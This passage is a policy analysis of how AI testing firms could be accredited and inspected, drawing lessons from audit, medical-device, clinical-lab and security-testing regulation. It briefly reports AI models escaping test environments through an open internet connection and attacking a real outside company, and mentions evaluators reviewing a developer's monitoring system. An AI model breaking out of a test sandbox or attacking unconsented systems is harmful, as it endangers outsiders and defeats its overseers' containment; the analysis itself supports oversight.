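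METR published all three figures and warned that none was robust, as an assessor would want. But it may have been using the method outside its working range. The interval around the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. An accreditation scope often includes a range, so a laboratory accredited to weigh objects of up to 200 kilograms can't issue an accredited certificate for a heavier one. If METR's method had an accredited ceiling, METR might have reported only that the model was above it. Readers would have learned less than they did from METR's post, but the result would have been harder to misquote.

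In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, reported two scores for the model on the same day. The model scored 62.7% on the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its working context. If two laboratories had reported these scores for the same test, and the permitted spread (σ) were 5 points, their results would have been more than seven σ apart.

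Both scores could be correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models like for like, while the other score measures what Astra can do with software built to suit it. An accredited laboratory would treat these as two methods and name the one it used in each report. This case fits ISO/IEC 17025 much better than METR's does, because the difference has a known source and ARC Prize labelled both results. A newspaper or legislator might still quote whichever score they preferred.

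### Would accreditation fix immature methods in place?

Accreditation could do harm if it came too early. Suppose that in 2025 an accreditation body had approved a set of software tasks with no rule on cheating. By the time GPT-5.6 Sol arrived, the method would have needed such a rule, and perhaps new tasks. A firm might have kept using the old version to avoid another assessment, and clients might have demanded that version because only it had the accreditation mark.

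Brundage and colleagues want to prevent frontier AI auditing from becoming a "checkbox exercise", and Kalkar and colleagues have a similar fear about streamlined checklists. Accreditors also have few established methods to approve. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists international standards for measuring classification accuracy, how well neural networks withstand adversarial attacks, and the robustness of image recognition. These standards suit narrow systems that do a defined job, and none describes how to test whether an AI agent can break into a company's network.

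ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to develop their own methods instead of using published ones, provided they plan the work, give it to competent staff and validate the result. Accreditation bodies can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods, or add new ones within agreed limits, without a new assessment each time. Under a flexible scope, the assessor examines how the laboratory develops and validates methods. For an AI testing firm, this would mean checking who designs the tasks, how the firm looks for cheating and who decides that a new evaluation harness is ready to use.

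Brundage and colleagues favour something similar for audits, with a standardised process in which auditors are free to choose specific methods. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would help with models that developers update every few weeks. An accredited test report applies only to the item the laboratory tested, but a reader cannot tell from the report whether the developer has since replaced that item.

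A flexible scope largely addresses the worry about frozen methods, but it does less to establish that the methods are any good. Kalkar and colleagues stress that a laboratory can apply a method properly even if the method cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. In 2016, for example, a council of scientists advising the US president concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from scientifically valid, although American courts had accepted it for decades. Similarly, a firm could measure a model's score on simulated networks very consistently without anyone knowing how well that score predicts attacks on real ones.

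Assessors would also need enough expertise to judge a firm's validation work, and the people who have it mostly work for developers or testing firms. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that an oversight body introduce requirements in stages, starting with what it can verify now, such as technical expertise and documented quality management, and adding validated methods as they emerge. The body would approve firms for particular categories of work, and a small firm could meet the quality requirements with detailed protocols instead of a compliance department. Chowdhury founded a company that sells evaluations, so she has a commercial interest in how such a scheme works. Introducing the requirements in this order seems sensible, as long as early approvals do not imply that a firm's scores predict real-world danger.

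### Would an assessor have found the open connection?

The rules on contracts in ISO/IEC 17025 are the part of the standard that best fits the accidents in Irregular's environments. Before work begins, a laboratory must make sure that the client's requirements are clear, documented and understood, and resolve any differences. Anthropic calls the open internet connection a misunderstanding with Irregular. If the two companies had written down that the environment must have no internet access, both would have had a reason to test it.

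Laboratories must also control and record conditions that could spoil their results. An open network connection can spoil a hacking test, because the model may look up the answer or, as happened here, attack a machine outside the test. A good assessor could therefore have asked for proof that the network was closed.

The assessor might not have asked, however. Davis and colleagues explain that aerospace auditors test the whole system to find faults in the system as a whole, while AI evaluation tends to examine parts. They cite research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. An assessor who checked the tasks, the scoring script and the staff's qualifications one by one could have missed a fault in how the environment connected to the outside world. An assessor who visits every two years also might not have visited between January,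 when the connection was open, and July, when Anthropic discovered it.

ISO/IEC 17025 is also mainly about getting results right. The 2005 edition expressly excluded safety requirements for operating laboratories, and the current edition has no general duty to protect outsiders from a test. UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, which can make a hacking test both more realistic and more dangerous to outsiders. An accreditation body could add containment rules, since EU law allows accreditation schemes to add sector-specific requirements. Anthropic's list for its evaluators would be a reasonable first draft of those rules.

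An accreditation body would then have to decide whom to accredit. Anthropic ran its own tests in environments that Irregular had built, so Anthropic was the laboratory and Irregular its supplier. OpenAI says Irregular ran the tests of its model, which would make Irregular the laboratory. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to check supplies that affect their results, but accrediting Irregular as a laboratory would not necessarily have covered the environments it sold to Anthropic. Chemistry has a separate standard for some suppliers. Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)* lists ISO 17034 for producers of reference materials, the samples with known properties that laboratories use to check their work. AI testing would need a similar standard for firms that build environments for others to use.

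### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some AI products to be assessed by a notified body. To become one, an organisation applies to the notifying authority in its own country, which checks its competence. SpringLex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* reproduces the rule that an authority may put forward only bodies that meet the Act's requirements. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate. An applicant without one can rely on other evidence, but the objection period is then two months.

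A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. Notified bodies can still charge the companies they assess. They also need liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability, and *Recital 126* of the Act, as reproduced by DATUREX, mentions "suitable cybersecurity requirements".

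A small testing firm would be more likely to enter this system as a subcontractor. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for assessments under the Act's own procedure, because those assessments cover both a company's quality management and its technical documentation. A firm that only runs tests does a small part of that work. A notified body can use a subcontractor only if the subcontractor meets the same requirements and the company under assessment agrees. The notified body must also inform its authority, remain fully responsible for the work and keep the relevant records for five years.

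A notified body can't delegate its judgement, though. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification organisation, pointed out in its response to proposed changes to the Act that a notified body must also carry out adequate tests itself, where appropriate, if the tests the company supplies are not good enough.

The notifying authority monitors the body after designation and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status. The Commission can also investigate doubts about the body's competence. This supervision is more continuous than what a firm would get from registering under AB 1405.

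#### Why frontier models are outside

The Act requires a notified body for only some high-risk systems. Developers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, may assess the systems themselves if they fully apply recognised European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body. AI in products such as machinery and medical devices may need one if the law on those products already requires outside assessment. Systems that screen job applicants are also high-risk, but their developers assess them without a notified body.

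Jacobs and colleagues criticise the Act's dependence on product law. If a product needed no outside assessment before, adding AI as a safety component does not normally make it high-risk under this part of the Act, even if the AI makes the product more dangerous. Some product laws fill this gap by requiring outside assessment, as the EU's machinery regulation does for certain safety functions that use machine learning.

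Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. The Act does not require developers to get a certificate before releasing a model, so a notified body has nothing to certify. When the Commission wants outside help with an evaluation, it appoints experts under Article 92.

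This division makes some sense because conformity assessment works best when a product has an intended purpose and a list of requirements to meet. An emotion-recognition system has a purpose that an assessor can examine, but a general-purpose model may write emails for one customer and look for software vulnerabilities for another. The two regimes overlap when a developer builds a high-risk product on its own model. The amending regulation empowers the AI Office to supervise many such products and states that the Commission should be responsible for assessing them before sale if they need outside assessment.

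#### How many notified bodies are there?

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act is unclear and may be very small. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish a list of these bodies. *Notification*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives 2 August 2025 as the date the notification rules began to apply.

DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric AI system. It described itself as the first accredited certification body for such systems under the Act. Accreditation is a step towards designation as a notified body, but neither DEKRA nor BSI had announced a designation by October, when Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* covered the market.

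The EU has postponed the rules that would create most of the demand. The rules for biometric and other listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amending regulation attributes the delay partly to late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that bodies that assess medical devices had already warned of a shortage of assessors.

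To speed things up, the EU now lets some bodies make a single application under both the AI Act and another product law. Under certain conditions, notified bodies for existing product laws may also assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI Act's rules for those products begin, so this option seems most useful to manufacturers that want an early assessment.

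#### BSI's October 2026 schemes

BSI launched three commercial AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026, and companies can buy them before any legal deadline.

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documentation, quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data | Preparation for the legal assessment, until BSI becomes a notified body |
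| Performance of large language model applications | Correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | An independent evaluation with strengths and areas to improve |
| Product-level risk management | How well the company identifies and controls the risks of a particular AI product | A certificate, a technical report and BSI's mark |

The biometric scheme is a pilot that follows the AI Act's procedure. The risk management scheme uses an American government framework and an international standard, and it targets products that don't legally need outside assessment.

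The language model scheme is closest to a testing firm's work, but BSI tests the finished application, such as a company's customer service chatbot, along with the company's data, prompts and safeguards. None of the measures Biometric Update describes concerns hacking ability, so a frontier developer would still need a firm like Irregular to test that.

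## What have regulators learned from supervising auditors, certifiers and security testers?

A regulator can vet a testing firm before it starts work, inspect the work it has done, or both. Company auditors, medical-device certifiers, clinical laboratories and security testers have worked under such rules for years. Most of the rules followed a scandal in which the checkers had missed something serious.

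| Firms | Who admits them | Who checks them later | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors of US listed companies | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | PCAOB, every year or every three years | Loss of registration, which ends this work |
| EU medical-device certifiers | National authorities, after a joint assessment with outside experts | National authorities, with a joint team for full re-assessments | Loss of designation |
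| US clinical laboratories | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency | State inspectors or private accreditors, every two years | Loss of certificate, and a two-year ban for owners |
| Testers of sensitive UK government systems | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), through its CHECK scheme | NCSC | Removal from the scheme |
| Security testers that join CREST | CREST, an industry body | CREST | Loss of accreditation; the firm may go on working |
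| Card-security assessors | Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council | The same council | Removal from its list |

### Company auditors after Enron

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another. Arthur Andersen passed its last review, by its rival Deloitte, within weeks of its client Enron's collapse. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB as a non-profit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator.

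A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a listed company. This registration works as a licence, because the PCAOB can refuse an application or revoke the registration later. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors read the files from some of a firm's audits, and the PCAOB then publishes how many of those audits lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a firm has 30 days to contest a draft report, and can later ask the SEC to review the findings before the public sees them.

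The PCAOB can also direct its inspectors to a weak area of auditing. According to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, auditors criticised companies' internal controls less and less often between 2005 and 2009, while more of the companies that had misstated their accounts received clean opinions on those controls. In 2010 the PCAOB told inspectors to examine the evidence behind such opinions more closely.

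The PCAOB can fine audit firms, revoke their registrations and ban individuals. With these penalties at stake, some auditors have cheated. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and had revised the files for those audits.

Staff can also prepare for an inspection without a leak if they can guess what inspectors will choose. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, by Aobdia and Petacchi, found that when large accounting firms inspected their own work, teams put extra effort into the audits that inspectors went on to select. This improved their chances of a good rating, and after getting one they reduced their effort. The study also found some evidence that clients' financial reporting improved in the inspection year, so even a predictable inspection may do some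 temporary good.

#### Did inspection improve audits?

The best evidence comes from the start of PCAOB inspections, which reached companies at different times depending on their auditors and financial years. Researchers could therefore compare companies already under the regime with those still waiting. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* did this and found that, once inspections had started, investors reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings and traded more when companies filed their annual reports. That suggests investors trusted the accounts more, but does not show that auditors caught more errors. *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation* cites other research that found better audits among firms exposed to inspection.

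*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* offers more direct evidence on how often to inspect. It compared audit firms outside the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. Clients of firms inspected annually got better audits, and paid higher fees, than clients of firms inspected every three years. The annually inspected firms have more than 100 clients and differ from smaller firms in other ways too. The study tried to allow for this by matching similar clients and following firms that moved from three-yearly to annual inspection, which makes it more likely that frequency itself had an effect.

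The PCAOB's inspection figures have become harder to interpret. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog estimates the odds of the Big Four's rate falling that much by chance at 1 in 14,000 and suggests that the regulator went easier on the firms. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Audits may also have improved, but the law keeps the inspection process confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed to the fall.

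The PCAOB is changing what it inspects. Its chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' systems of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). A new standard for those systems takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Focusing on systems may let inspectors cover more of a firm's work. But the favourable studies come from years when inspectors relied more on files, so they do not establish that checking systems works as well.

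#### What AI testing could borrow

The most useful part of this regime for AI testing is an inspector who can demand the records of a finished job. At a testing firm, those would include the contract, transcripts, network settings and scoring decisions. Brundage and colleagues want the government to give final approval to the standards of their proposed "auditor of auditors", which would give a private body some public authority. The PCAOB's funding model would also work for AI testing. Its money comes mainly from a levy on listed companies, so its inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect. AI developers could pay a similar levy.

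The audit inspectors' benchmark is harder to copy because they judge audits against detailed standards that AI evaluation lacks. They also have thousands of audits to choose from, while a testing firm with four clients might complete a dozen evaluations a year. An inspector could review all of them, but readers could easily work out which developer a published criticism concerned. Bad audits are sometimes discovered when a company restates its accounts, but a wrong estimate of a model's hacking ability may never be discovered.

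The PCAOB cannot simply take on this job. Its authority covers the auditors of listed companies and of securities brokers but not firms that test AI models, even though it created a "Super Intelligence Unit" in its enforcement division in November 2026 (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

### Device certifiers after the PIP fraud

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone that its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland announced its factory visits in advance, and PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) reports that nobody had tested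 the implants in a laboratory. The fraud came out in 2010, after the French regulator noticed from doctors' reports that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often.

Certifiers already had the power to make unannounced visits, but few used it. Between February 2013 and February 2014, officials assessed 22 of these certifiers, called notified bodies in EU law. Only five had ever made an unannounced visit. Another 14 had reserved the right to do so in their contracts, terms or certificates but had never used it.

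#### Joint assessments and surprise visits

National authorities still designate notified bodies, but since 2013 designation has required a joint assessment with experts from the Commission and other member states. The first joint assessments were voluntary and covered bodies already certifying devices. The assessors found five to 20 failings at each body, and in about half of the countries at least one failing was major. The most common problems were poor evidence of staff qualifications, shallow reviews of manufacturers' clinical evidence and too little sampling of technical files.

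As a result of the assessments, one body lost its designation and others had to suspend or narrow their work. At one body, a check of 689 certificates led to the suspension of 45 and the withdrawal of 18, EU Reporter reports. A national authority had approved the body that issued them.

The Commission also recommended that certifiers make random, unannounced factory visits and test samples from production. To catch another case like PIP, it advised them to compare how much raw material a manufacturer had bought with how many products it had made. A company that bought little medical silicone but sold many implants would have to explain the difference. By April 2014, most of the 42 certifiers that attended two meetings in Brussels had begun unannounced visits or trials of them.

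#### Better certifiers, but slow entry

The Commission has judged its own reform favourably, saying in its *PIP Action Plan* that joint assessments helped national authorities interpret the criteria in the same way. The suspended certificates are stronger evidence that the reform worked, because they show that the assessors found specific work that did not meet the rules.

Effects on patients are much less clear. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) reports no major safety crisis since the EU introduced stricter rules in 2017, but the Commission could not determine how much of this was due to better certification. National authorities audit certifiers, review staff records and examine technical files. There is no direct central supervision, and the Commission still finds oversight uneven.

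Designation has become slow, taking 1,041 days on average, although the most recent body to complete the process needed 745. Even the shorter wait would be awkward for an AI testing firm, because several generations of models could be released and replaced before the firm could start work.

The EU may now relax the checks that come afterwards. Under MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022), official guidance on the medical-device rules, each body faces a full re-assessment after three years and then every fourth year. The Commission has proposed making both intervals five years, according to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time*. In December 2025 it also proposed making routine audits of manufacturers less frequent and limiting unannounced audits to "for-cause" ones, according to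 *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

There is a case for fewer routine checks. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* relays complaints that annual sampling of technical files created work without obvious safety gains. However, a visit "for cause" requires somebody to suspect a problem first. The ruptures of PIP's breast implants were cause for suspicion, but the authorities seem to have heard about only a limited number of them.

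#### Surprise visits to a test environment

Surprise inspections would suit AI testing well because an inspector might not have to travel. The inspector could log in to a test environment and try to reach an outside website. Success would prove that the environment was open to the internet, though failure would not prove it secure.

AI testing also has a close equivalent to comparing silicone purchases with implants. The developer's computers record how often a testing firm calls a model, so an inspector could compare those records with the transcripts the firm has kept. A large gap would mean missing transcripts. In Anthropic's case, its own search overlooked a set of transcripts that included the January incident. A similar count might have revealed that sooner.

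Joint assessment could also help governments that have few AI experts. But while laboratory tests can distinguish industrial from medical silicone, AI assessors have no comparable way to check whether an evaluation revealed everything a model can do.

### Clinical laboratories and Theranos

In 1987 American journalists described laboratories where overworked technicians rushed through cervical smears and missed cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the following year. Laboratories now need a certificate from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to test human samples for diagnosis or treatment.

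A new laboratory can begin work with a registration certificate from CMS, before it has been fully inspected. Inspectors normally visit within about a year. After that, state officials inspect the laboratory every two years, unless it has chosen a CMS-approved private accreditor. Laboratories that run only simple tests, such as many pregnancy tests, are exempt from routine inspections.

Laboratories must also take proficiency tests for many common measurements, usually three times a year. Staff must treat the organiser's samples like a patient's and may not send them to another laboratory. A laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose the right to run that test. For serious violations, CMS can fine the laboratory or suspend or revoke its certificate. After a revocation, the owners may not run any laboratory for two years.

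There is no clear evidence that these powers improved results. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the available data were too poor to show how common serious problems were. From 1998 to 2004, CMS proposed sanctions against more than 9,000 laboratories but imposed them on only about 500. Laboratories could usually avoid a penalty by fixing the problem in time. That may have been sensible, but it gave them little reason to fix problems before an inspection.

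#### What the inspectors saw at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed that it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Its laboratory had a CLIA certificate. When a state inspector visited in December 2013, staff showed the inspector a room of ordinary commercial analysers. The inspector did not see the company's own machine, the Edison, which was in another room downstairs, and found only minor problems.

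Federal inspectors visited Theranos in September 2015, the month a former employee complained to CMS, and again in November. They found that faults in a blood-clotting test put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and that the company's Edison device had often failed its own quality checks. Theranos later voided two years of Edison results. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016. In a 2017 settlement, CMS withdrew the revocation and Theranos agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years.

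The two visits took place under the same law, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference. In 2013, the laboratory largely decided what the inspector saw. In 2015, the inspectors had a complaint from a former employee and examined the laboratory's quality records in detail.

Proficiency testing might have exposed the Edison's problems earlier, but according to former employees, Theranos ran the organisers' samples on commercial analysers. Even if it had used the Edison, the results would have been difficult to interpret, because organisers normally compare a laboratory's results with those of others using the same equipment, and no other laboratory had an Edison.

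An AI testing firm could cheat in much the same way by using its best staff and harness for an accreditor's comparison and a cheaper setup for clients. An inspector would therefore need to see records of paid work as well as the comparison. Several firms also have test suites that nobody else uses, so the accreditor has nothing to compare them with, as was the case with the Edison.

CLIA's provisional start would be easier to apply to AI testing. A small firm could begin low-risk work, such as sending questions to a public model, while it waited for its first inspection. Letting it run hacking tests on models without safeguards during that time would be a poor idea, because one mistake could harm people outside the firm. A complaints channel for staff would also matter, because an engineer would know about a hidden server or a connection left open long before an inspector did.

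### Penetration testers and card-security assessors

Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The British schemes for these testers arose from practical needs rather than a single scandal. Buyers had trouble telling competent testers from incompetent ones, and government departments needed people they could trust with sensitive systems.

The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, admits firms to the CHECK scheme. Each firm must have team leaders with approved qualifications and staff with security clearance. The NCSC supervises firms' work under the scheme and can remove a firm, but that firm could still test private companies' systems.

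CREST, which works more widely, assesses testing companies' policies and methods and sets exams for individuals. In 2020 it suspended some of those exams after documents from NCC Group, a large testing company, leaked online and appeared to contain notes on the exams' content. An exam can show that a tester knows the techniques, but it is weaker evidence if candidates have already seen the questions, and it doesn't show how a firm behaves on a real job.

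#### What CREST's AI module covers

On 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic disclosed the incidents in Irregular's environments, CREST launched an optional module called AI-Enabled Penetration Testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, it covers the responsible use of AI by firms that test ordinary computer systems. Such a firm might use an AI agent to look for security holes in a bank's network. The module does not accredit firms to test AI models, so a developer should not treat it as evidence that a firm can measure a model's hacking ability.

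The name could easily mislead a client, but the two kinds of work carry a similar risk. A penetration tester's AI agent could leave the bank's network and enter someone else's, much as the models in Irregular's environments did. If CREST strictly limited which networks these agents can enter, an accreditor of AI testing firms could adopt the same requirements.

CREST moved quickly, publishing a report on testers' use of AI and a set of principles in March, a charter in June and the module in July. Infosecurity Magazine later listed the first ten accredited firms, which include companies in Europe, India and the United States. CREST was able to do this partly because it already had members, assessors and a complaints process. A body for AI testing firms would have to build those first, unless an existing accreditor took on the work. There is no evidence yet on whether the module makes tests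 safer.

#### When an approved assessor's client is breached

The payment card industry has more experience with approved firms whose clients suffer an attack. Five card companies founded the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council in 2006, after merging their separate security rules into one standard. The council approves assessors, who check whether shops and payment processors follow the standard. Assessors need training and must renew their approval regularly. The council can review their reports, put a firm under closer supervision or remove it from the list of approved assessors.

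If criminals steal card data from an assessed company, the card companies can require it to be investigated by a forensic firm from a separate approved list. That firm cannot be the company's own assessor, and it reports to both the company and the card companies. The company may lose its compliant status, and its bank may face charges, which the bank normally passes on to the company. The assessor does not automatically lose its approval.

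Two well-known victims of card data theft had passed security assessments not long before. An approved assessor found Heartland Payment Systems compliant in April 2008, the year thieves took data from about 130 million cards. The retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking 40 million card numbers. After the Heartland breach, Visa removed the firm from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

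The executive may have been right, since a company can pass an assessment and let its security lapse a month later. Verizon, whose staff include approved assessors, reported that only 27.9% of the organisations it studied in 2019 were fully compliant when it checked between annual assessments. But an investigator who knows how thieves got in can nearly always find some rule that the company broke. If a breach always means that the company wasn't compliant, no breach can count as evidence against the standard or the assessment. None of this shows whether approved assessors reduce breaches, which would require a comparison with similar companies that had no assessor.

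An AI accreditor could make the same mistake by withdrawing a firm's accreditation after an accident and declaring the scheme sound. It would learn more by publishing when it last examined the firm, what its assessors looked at and whether they saw the fault.

The separate list of investigators is worth copying. Irregular investigated its own environments in 2026, and METR could review Anthropic's incidents only by invitation. But there are so few AI testing firms that it might be hard to find an investigator that neither competes with the firm under review nor works for the same developers. Security firms that investigate ordinary breaches could examine the network, even if they couldn't assess the model's behaviour.

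AI testing firms can also adopt a sound practice from penetration testing without any new institution. Before a test, the owner signs a document that names the systems the tester may attack and gives a contact in case something goes wrong. This protects outsiders only if the model attacks nothing else, and the real company that Opus 4.7 attacked had never agreed to be a target.

### Entry checks compared with later inspection

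Andersen, Theranos, PIP's certifier and Heartland's assessor all had whatever approval their work required when things went wrong. This is evidence against relying on entry checks, but it is weaker than it may seem, because unfit firms that were kept out had no chance to cause a scandal. Entry checks do stop some firms. One of the first five mandatory joint assessments of device certifiers led to an applicant being rejected.

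The evidence for inspecting firms after they enter the market is better than the evidence for entry checks. Studies of PCAOB inspections link them to more credible accounts and probably to better audits. Joint assessments after the PIP breast implant scandal found dozens of unsound certificates at a body that had passed its entry check long before. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat also supports checking finished work, though it changed how the auditors were paid at the same time.

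The value of an inspection depends on how freely the inspector can choose what to look at. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP repeatedly and a state inspector visited Theranos, but both companies controlled what the inspectors saw. The useful inspections relied on surprise, records the company had not tidied up, or a tip from an insider.

Entry checks and later inspections also catch different faults, so a regulator could sensibly keep a light version of the entry checks. Food safety has similar layers. As Brundage and colleagues describe, farmers, processors and government inspectors each test milk at a different stage and with different methods, so a later test may catch contamination that an earlier one missed.

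For AI testing firms, what inspectors choose to examine would matter as much as when they arrive. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, and six of them had led to incidents. The chance that an inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would see at least one of the six is roughly

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. An inspector who tried the internet connection from inside one of the affected environments would have found the fault in minutes. Sampling files works for the PCAOB because serious deficiencies turned up in a fifth or a quarter of the Big Four audits it examined in most recent years. Escapes from a test are far rarer, so inspectors should examine the test environments first and use software to search the transcripts.

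Inspection after an incident also comes too late to protect the first victim. An inspector who visited Irregular in June 2026 would have arrived five months after the first incident. Each dangerous test therefore needs a check of its environment before it starts, as Anthropic now asks of its evaluators. Vetting the firm once, when it enters the market, would not replace this check, because an engineer can open a connection the day after the assessor leaves.

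## Can a testing firm be independent when the developer pays and controls access?

A testing firm can pass every inspection of its records and test environments and still write reports that are too favorable to its clients. The developer may pay the firm, decide whether it can see an unreleased model, and control what it can publish. Some firms depend on the developer in only some of these ways. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Accenture is to have employee-like access at Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying for the work.

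### How each dependency can bend a report

Suppose a testing firm earns $1 million a year from each of four developers. If one drops the firm after a critical report, the firm loses a quarter of its revenue and may have to lay off several people. This can affect the next report even if nobody lies. Staff might write "we found no clear evidence of" instead of "we could not rule out", or leave out a worrying result because they ran out of time to check it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an auditor's business would dry up after an unfavourable report.

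A testing firm can also earn money from the developer through other work. Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools, NPR reports, and neither company's press release about the evaluators addressed the possible conflict.

A testing firm that refuses payment from developers still faces pressure to keep its access. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registration law, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Both statements are evidence of an incentive, but neither proves that anyone has softened a finding.

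A developer's control of access can also weaken a report even when the testers feel no pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A firm working on such short notice may truthfully report that it found nothing dangerous, and readers may feel reassured about abilities it never examined.

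*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined twelve African AI evaluation projects. It found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding or model access it needed had at most partial independence. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires that evaluators can repeat their tests and keep assessing over time. The definition is reasonable because METR, for example, can choose its own methods and still lose the ability to use them if a developer withdraws access.

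A developer can limit what evaluators publish after they finish their work. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August and published their review in October. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. There are good reasons to withhold instructions for evading a monitoring system, but readers can't allow for omissions they don't know about.

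### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators working inside a developer also rely on its staff, who know which logs are worth reading and which safeguards keep failing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on it.

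KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the accounts of three fired employees. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get IT staff to disconnect it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said in the letter that they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts.

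OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to bring in outside assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

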